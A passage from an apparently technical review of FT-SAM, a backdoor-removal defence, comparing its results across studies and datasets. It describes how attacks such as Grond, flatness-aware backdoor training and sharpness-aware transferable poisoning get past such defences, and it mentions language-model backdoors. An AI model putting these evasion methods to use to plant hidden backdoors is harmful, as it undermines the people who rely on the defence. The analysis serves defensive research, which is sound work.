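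Zhu, Liang and Wu tested an attacker who really does have only queries. FT-SAM's average ASR rose to 75.10%, the highest of the six defences they tried, while SAU's was the lowest at 43.23%. A clean model reached 56.98%, so FT-SAM left the model about 18 points more vulnerable than one that never had a backdoor. (They also tested triggers that an attacker prepares on other defended models. The published column for FT-SAM exactly repeats i-BAU's results from another experiment, so there is no usable figure.)

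*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) found a similar ranking on GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset. An attacker with unlimited queries reactivated backdoors somewhat less often after SAU than after the paper's own pruning method, which was about as vulnerable as FT-SAM.

Limiting queries should help, since Zhu, Liang and Wu let the attacker query the model up to 10,000 times per image and see its scores for each class. Adding random noise to every query did little to protect the FT-SAM model. Raising the noise from the lowest level to the highest cut accuracy from 92.13% to 70.12%, but the altered trigger still succeeded 74.57% of the time.

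## How does the method fare in other groups' tests, on other models and against prepared attackers?

FT-SAM works almost as well in other researchers' tests as in its designers' when the images are small and the attack is ordinary. It is less reliable on larger images, and it usually fails against an attacker who plants the backdoor without making a few neurons stand out.

### Scores from another group

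In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) chose FT-SAM as one of seventeen strong defences to test a new attack against. They first tested FT-SAM against twelve existing attacks on CIFAR-10, then against eight of these on GTSRB, a traffic-sign dataset, and ImageNet200, which has larger photographs in 200 classes. The defender had clean images amounting to 1% of the training data.

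The table averages their results over the existing attacks, with ACC first and ASR second, in per cent.

| Dataset and network | Attacks | Default poisoning ratio | Clean images | No defence | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 12 | 5% | 500 | 93.4 / 98.8 | 91.6 / 5.4 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 8 | 5% | about 390 | 97.1 / 96.8 | 93.2 / 11.0 |
| ImageNet200, InceptionNeXt-Small | 8 | 5% | 2,600 | 80.2 / 95.1 | 79.1 / 32.9 |

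(Each ImageNet200 class holds only 0.5% of the data, so a clean-label attack there must have poisoned less than the default.)

On CIFAR-10, FT-SAM cut ASR to 5.24% or less for ten of the twelve attacks. The exceptions were Narcissus (23.98%), a clean-label attack whose trigger imitates features of the target class, and the feature-space attack Adap-Blend (22.4%). Using the same number of clean images, Zhu and colleagues had reported an ASR of less than 5% for all ten attacks they tested.

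The other fine-tuning defences did much worse. Average ASR on CIFAR-10 was 28.4% after i-BAU, 30.7% after feature shift tuning, 38.0% after BTI-DBF and 42.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. In this test, feature shift tuning left ASR at 100% for Blended and 99.99% for another attack, AdvDoor, although *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* reports stable performance across attack settings. Feature shift tuning did beat FT-SAM on Adap-Blend, with an ASR of 1.19%.

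Xu and Koffas tested FT-SAM independently of its designers and had no stake in it. However, they had a reason to show a strong defence defeating older attacks, because that makes their own attack look better. They also ran FT-SAM from the BackdoorBench code with its default settings, and that code is not independent of the method's designers.

In the 2024 edition of BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues list FT-SAM among 32 defences and report 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence, across four networks, four datasets and five poisoning ratios. Three of FT-SAM's designers worked on the benchmark, so its scores are a broader check but not an independent replication.

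### Larger images and more classes

On ImageNet200, FT-SAM either worked very well or hardly at all. It cut ASR to 2.21% or less for five attacks but left it at 98.90% for AdvDoor, 83.37% for Narcissus and 76.00% for SSDT, whose trigger works only on images from classes the attacker has picked. (All the SSDT scores on this dataset are even whole numbers, which suggests they come from the 50 test images of a single class.) i-BAU had almost the same average ASR, 32.8%, and left no attack above 62%, but its clean accuracy was nearly four points lower.

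AdvDoor and Narcissus both use triggers that an attacker computes to push a network toward the target class. Such a trigger contains patterns that the network may already associate with that class, so fine-tuning on clean images does little to remove the association. The trigger might also sometimes make a model without a backdoor predict the target class. But the type of trigger can't be the full explanation, because FT-SAM cut AdvDoor's success rate to 1.23% on CIFAR-10.

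The shortened training schedule may partly explain why three of the eight backdoors still worked. With the default settings, FT-SAM lowered accuracy on ImageNet200 from about 80% to 46.5%, so Xu and Koffas cut the fine-tuning to 25 epochs. They argue that this does no harm, since FT-SAM usually converged within 20 epochs on CIFAR-10. But it may not converge as quickly on larger images with a different network, so a longer run with gentler settings might have removed more backdoors. Still, a real defender who saw accuracy fall sharply would also shorten the run, and would have no way of knowing that some backdoors remained.

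In Xu and Koffas's test, the method reduced accuracy on GTSRB by 3.9 points, compared with 0.3 in Zhu and colleagues' own test. Zhu and colleagues gave the defender 5% of the training data, or about 46 images per class, while Xu and Koffas gave it about nine per class. The two tests also used different networks. Zhu and colleagues chose a larger radius for GTSRB than for CIFAR-10, whereas Xu and Koffas report using default settings.

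### Why scores for the same attack disagree

Different papers sometimes use the same name for different attacks. Zhu and colleagues' Blended trigger is a picture of Hello Kitty, while Xu and Koffas blended in random noise. FT-SAM left an attack success rate of 4.91% with the Hello Kitty trigger and 1.73% with the noise trigger, but we can't infer much from the difference about who ran the defence better.

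The backdoors' success rates before any defence also vary. In one table in Zhu and colleagues' paper, a white-square backdoor initially worked only 74.20% of the time, and a version that shifts every label worked only 28.62% of the time. Xu and Koffas's white-square backdoor worked every time. FT-SAM reduced these rates to 1.31%, 1.11% and 2.84% respectively, so in this case the stronger attack made little difference to the final rate.

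Changes to FT-SAM's settings seem to matter more. Min and colleagues' milder version failed against Blended at a poisoning ratio of 1%, where Zhu and colleagues' full procedure had worked. The settings are the most likely cause, but not the only possible one, because the two studies also used different networks and triggers. Anyone comparing a new defence with FT-SAM can make FT-SAM look weak by using settings that are too mild.

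### What defence papers tend to leave out

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences on security and AI. More than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K, the standard set of larger photographs in a thousand classes. Few papers considered clean-label attacks, and almost none reported the time and memory their defence needs or considered an attacker who knows which defence to expect.

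Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with five attacks, three datasets and four types of network, including a vision transformer. Defences that looked strong on easy datasets often did much worse on harder ones and against stealthier attacks. FT-SAM fits this pattern, as it succeeded almost completely on CIFAR-10 but failed in three of eight cases on ImageNet200.

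The FT-SAM paper appeared at a conference outside those nine, so it is not one of the 183. Its evaluation is better than many of theirs in some respects, with three datasets and two clean-label attacks, but all its images are small.

Tests also often omit a defence's effect on models that have no backdoor. This matters for FT-SAM because a cautious defender would use it on every downloaded model, and most of those are presumably clean. A clean model may lose two or four points of accuracy, and the defender gains only reassurance.

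### Transformers, language models and federated learning

All the FT-SAM scores above come from convolutional networks, and backdoors don't behave the same way in other kinds of network. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) planted several attacks in ResNet-18, VGG16 (another convolutional network) and a small vision transformer, all on CIFAR-10. The white-square and Blended attacks worked in all three. WaNet's ASR was 98.5% in ResNet-18 but 22.12% in the transformer. BppAttack, which slightly reduces the number of colours in an image, had an ASR of 99.8% in ResNet-18 but 3.47% in the transformer.

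Tajalli and colleagues also ranked the attacks by how clearly the model's features separate triggered images from clean ones. The two convolutional networks gave similar rankings, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.73, where 1 means the same order. The correlation between ResNet-18 and the transformer was only 0.35, partly because some attacks had barely worked in the transformer. Transformers may therefore store backdoors differently, which matters for a defence that depends on how convolutional networks store them.

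None of the studies that report a link between weight norms and trigger response tests it in a transformer. Tajalli and colleagues left the transformer out of their measurements of trigger-activated change (TAC) and the channel-Lipschitz bound because both measures rely on convolutional channels. They say researchers would first have to decide what to measure instead, such as attention heads or the neurons in the fully connected layers. Those neurons look like the easiest place to start, since each has a vector of incoming weights and a response that can change when the trigger is present.

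FT-SAM's published settings would also need retuning for a large language model. All the weights share the method's radius, so each one moves less in a bigger model. Spread evenly over 7 billion weights, a radius of 2 would move each by about 0.0024% of its size, or 25 times less than in PreAct-ResNet18.

Language models also allow kinds of trigger that image classifiers don't. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) uses the length of the input as the trigger, alone or with a trigger phrase.

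In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data, and a server merges the results. Wu and colleagues treat this as a special case because the attacker controls only some of the participants. A server with a few clean images could run FT-SAM on the merged model, but if training then continues, the malicious participants can keep sending poisoned updates. Models purified with FT-SAM relearn a backdoor from a handful of triggered images, so a single clean-up would probably not last.

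### Flat regions can protect a backdoor

FT-SAM fine-tunes a model to keep its loss on clean images low when its weights change slightly. An attacker who controls training can train for the same property on triggered images with the attacker's label.

Suppose a backdoor depends on one weight, which the attacker leaves at 1, and the defender's fine-tuning moves it to 1.5. This removes the backdoor if the trigger works only when the weight is between 0.8 and 1.2, but not if it works anywhere between 0 and 2.

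In *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (ECCV 2024), Pham, Ta and colleagues used SAM while the model was learning the backdoor, then trained it further on clean images, so that it had in effect already been through a defence and kept its backdoor. They report that this makes several existing attacks more resistant to fine-tuning.

To see why, they mixed the weights of the attacker's model with those of the fine-tuned model in varying proportions. With ordinary poisoning, ASR fell to almost zero as the mix moved towards the fine-tuned model, but with their method it stayed high at every proportion on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The gradients on clean images also stayed small during fine-tuning, so the defender's training changed the weights little.

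FT-SAM was meant to overcome small gradients, but it does so less well where the loss is flat. In the earlier example of a single weight with the loss $5(w-1)^2$, adaptive SAM gave a gradient of about 1.01. If the loss were a hundred times flatter, the gradient would be about 0.01, and the defender's step would be a hundred times smaller. So in principle, an attacker who finds a region where the loss on clean images is flat enough can slow both FT-SAM and ordinary fine-tuning.

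The results also count against a strong version of the sharpness explanation. Backdoored models may tend to sit in sharper minima, but they don't have to. Karim and colleagues' flatness penalty weakened a backdoor during poisoned training, but Pham and colleagues sought flatness with a different method and kept their backdoor working. *BAD-BOOM* takes an approach similar to Pham and colleagues' in language models.

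### Poisons that carry over to other models

Attackers also use SAM when they can't control the victim's training. They have to design poisoned data on a stand-in model, and that data may not work on the real one. Changing the model is a bit like changing its weights, so poison that still works after the stand-in's weights move is more likely to work on another model. He et al. built their sharpness-aware poisoning attack on this idea, and researchers have since extended it beyond images.

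Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, used SAM to attack models that process program code. The attacker puts poisoned code in public repositories without knowing what else the victim will train on. The researchers trained a stand-in model with SAM and used it to choose triggers made of ordinary-looking variable names. When the victim's data came from a different dataset, the attack succeeded 80.1% of the time on average, and 73.2% of the time with a defence in place. Attacks with fixed triggers also transferred well, but failed when there was a defence.

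Recommender systems have a similar problem, though poisoning them needs no trigger. An attacker registers fake users whose activity makes the system recommend a chosen product to real users. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) first measured how much weaker an existing attack becomes on another model. The attack raised the target products' hit ratio (how often they reach a user's top ten recommendations) by 32% on the stand-in model but by only 16% to 22% on three others. They then designed the fake users against the worst nearby version of the stand-in instead of the stand-in itself, and report that this made the attack transfer significantly better.

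In both cases the attacker uses flatness in a stand-in model or in designing the poison, and the victim's model need not be flat. Tan and colleagues compared pairs of poisoned and clean models, and the gap in sharpness was largest in the pair with a sharpness-aware attack. A defender therefore can't conclude from these attacks that flattening the victim's model would be useless.

### Backdoors that don't stand out in the weights

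Wu and colleagues remark that when a defence relies on an observation about backdoors, attackers soon find a way to make backdoors that don't fit it. FT-SAM relies on the observation that backdoor neurons tend to have large weights, and Xu and Koffas set out to design an attack that doesn't produce such weights.

In the Grond attack, the attacker trains the model and then hands it over. During training, the attacker repeatedly finds the channels that channel-Lipschitzness pruning would flag and replaces their weights with average ones. The model has to relearn the backdoor each time, which eventually spreads the backdoor over many neurons. The trigger is a faint pattern that pushes images toward the target class.

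After FT-SAM, Grond's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 80.07% at a poisoning ratio of 5% and 76.92% at 0.5%. FT-SAM still did better than the four other fine-tuning methods at every ratio tested. On ImageNet200 it did not lower the ASR, which was 94.11% before and 95.05% after.

Xu and Koffas tested the same kind of trigger in an InceptionNeXt network on CIFAR-10, with and without the step that hides the backdoor. Without that step, FT-SAM cut ASR from 96.81% to 2.37%, but with it, ASR was still 92.02% after FT-SAM. The backdoor's survival therefore depends on how the network stores it, not just on the trigger.

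Xu and Koffas conclude that Grond survives because it keeps the weights of backdoor neurons small, which defeats FT-SAM's main mechanism. The result fits that reading, but it also fits another. A model that has to rebuild its backdoor after every round of resets may learn several redundant versions of it, and redundancy would protect it from fine-tuning whatever the size of the weights. The same experiment offers some evidence against the emphasis on outliers. Without the hiding step, channel-Lipschitzness pruning left ASR at 96.57% in this network, so it had not found the channels that mattered, yet FT-SAM removed the backdoor. (Pruning of this kind also fails on PreAct-ResNet18, so it may simply not suit the network.)

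Two further observations support the idea that Grond's backdoor is less concentrated. Xu and Koffas used the real trigger to find the neurons with the highest TAC. By deleting these neurons, they could remove each of ten existing backdoors and keep good accuracy, but with Grond the deletions damaged accuracy too. They also plotted how far FT-SAM moved the weights of each of 512 neurons in a late layer. In the white-square model, a few neurons changed far more than the rest. In the Grond model, the changes were smaller and no neurons stood out in this way.

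However, hiding the backdoor is not enough by itself to withstand FT-SAM. On DenseNet-121, FT-SAM cut Grond's ASR to between 17% and 24%. On InceptionNeXt-Tiny, the result depended on which network the attacker had used to design the trigger. FT-SAM cut ASR to 2.17% when the attacker had used a ResNet-18, but only to 90.14% when they had used the same type of network as the victim.

Ordinary attacks don't always leave outliers either. Tajalli and colleagues calculated the highest channel-Lipschitz bound in each of their models. It was 6.09 in a clean CIFAR-10 model and 5.76 in one with a Blended backdoor that worked 94.8% of the time. On CIFAR-100, it was 4.92 in the clean model and 4.64 in one with a white-square backdoor that worked every time. A high maximum across the network is therefore not a reliable sign of a backdoor, though a backdoor channel could still stand out within its own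 layer.

They also combined the bound with TAC. For each channel in the last convolutional layer, they divided its TAC by the TAC of the same-numbered channel in a clean model, then multiplied by the bound. If the trigger changes a channel's output by 6 in the backdoored model and by 2 in the clean one, and the bound is 4, the product is 12. The division is meant to remove the part of the response that any model would show, which the earlier plots of norm against TAC didn't do. The correction is rough because the channels of two separately trained networks needn't match.

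The table sets these values beside Xu and Koffas's scores for the same attacks, all on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. The product is an average over channels. Where the attack poisons data, the ratio is 5%. (DFBA instead edits the weights of one channel in each layer directly.)

| Attack | Highest bound | Average product | ASR after FT-SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grond | 3.60 | 1.87 | 80.1 |
| Narcissus | 7.37 | 2.15 | 24.0 |
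| Adap-Blend | 5.60 | 3.34 | 22.4 |
| Blended | 6.49 | 3.68 | 1.7 |
| DFST | 6.16 | 3.70 | 0.0 |
| WaNet | 6.33 | 9.30 | 1.0 |
| DFBA | 17.8 | 10.2 | 5.2 |
| White square | 6.59 | 16.2 | 2.8 |
| BppAttack | 9.42 | 21.0 | 1.0 |

The three attacks with the lowest products survive FT-SAM best. Ranking the attacks by the bound alone gives a different order, since Narcissus has a higher bound than the white square. This suggests that FT-SAM works best on backdoors that rely on channels with both a strong response to the trigger and a large bound, more than on large weights alone.

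The pattern is based on nine attacks, and the two sets of measurements come from different models, though the two papers share authors. Adap-Blend worked only 53.9% of the time in Tajalli and colleagues' model, so its low product may partly reflect a weak backdoor. Blended's product is only slightly higher than Adap-Blend's, yet FT-SAM removed the Blended backdoor almost completely.

Grond leaves few outliers for a defence to delete. FT-SAM is less exposed to this problem because it perturbs every weight, but its adaptive rule perturbs large weights most, which doesn't help when the backdoor avoids them. A defender who only looked for high bounds would rate the Grond model, at 3.60, as less suspicious than the clean one, at 6.09. An unusually low bound might also be a warning sign, but Tajalli and colleagues report only one clean ResNet-18 per dataset, so the normal range is unknown.
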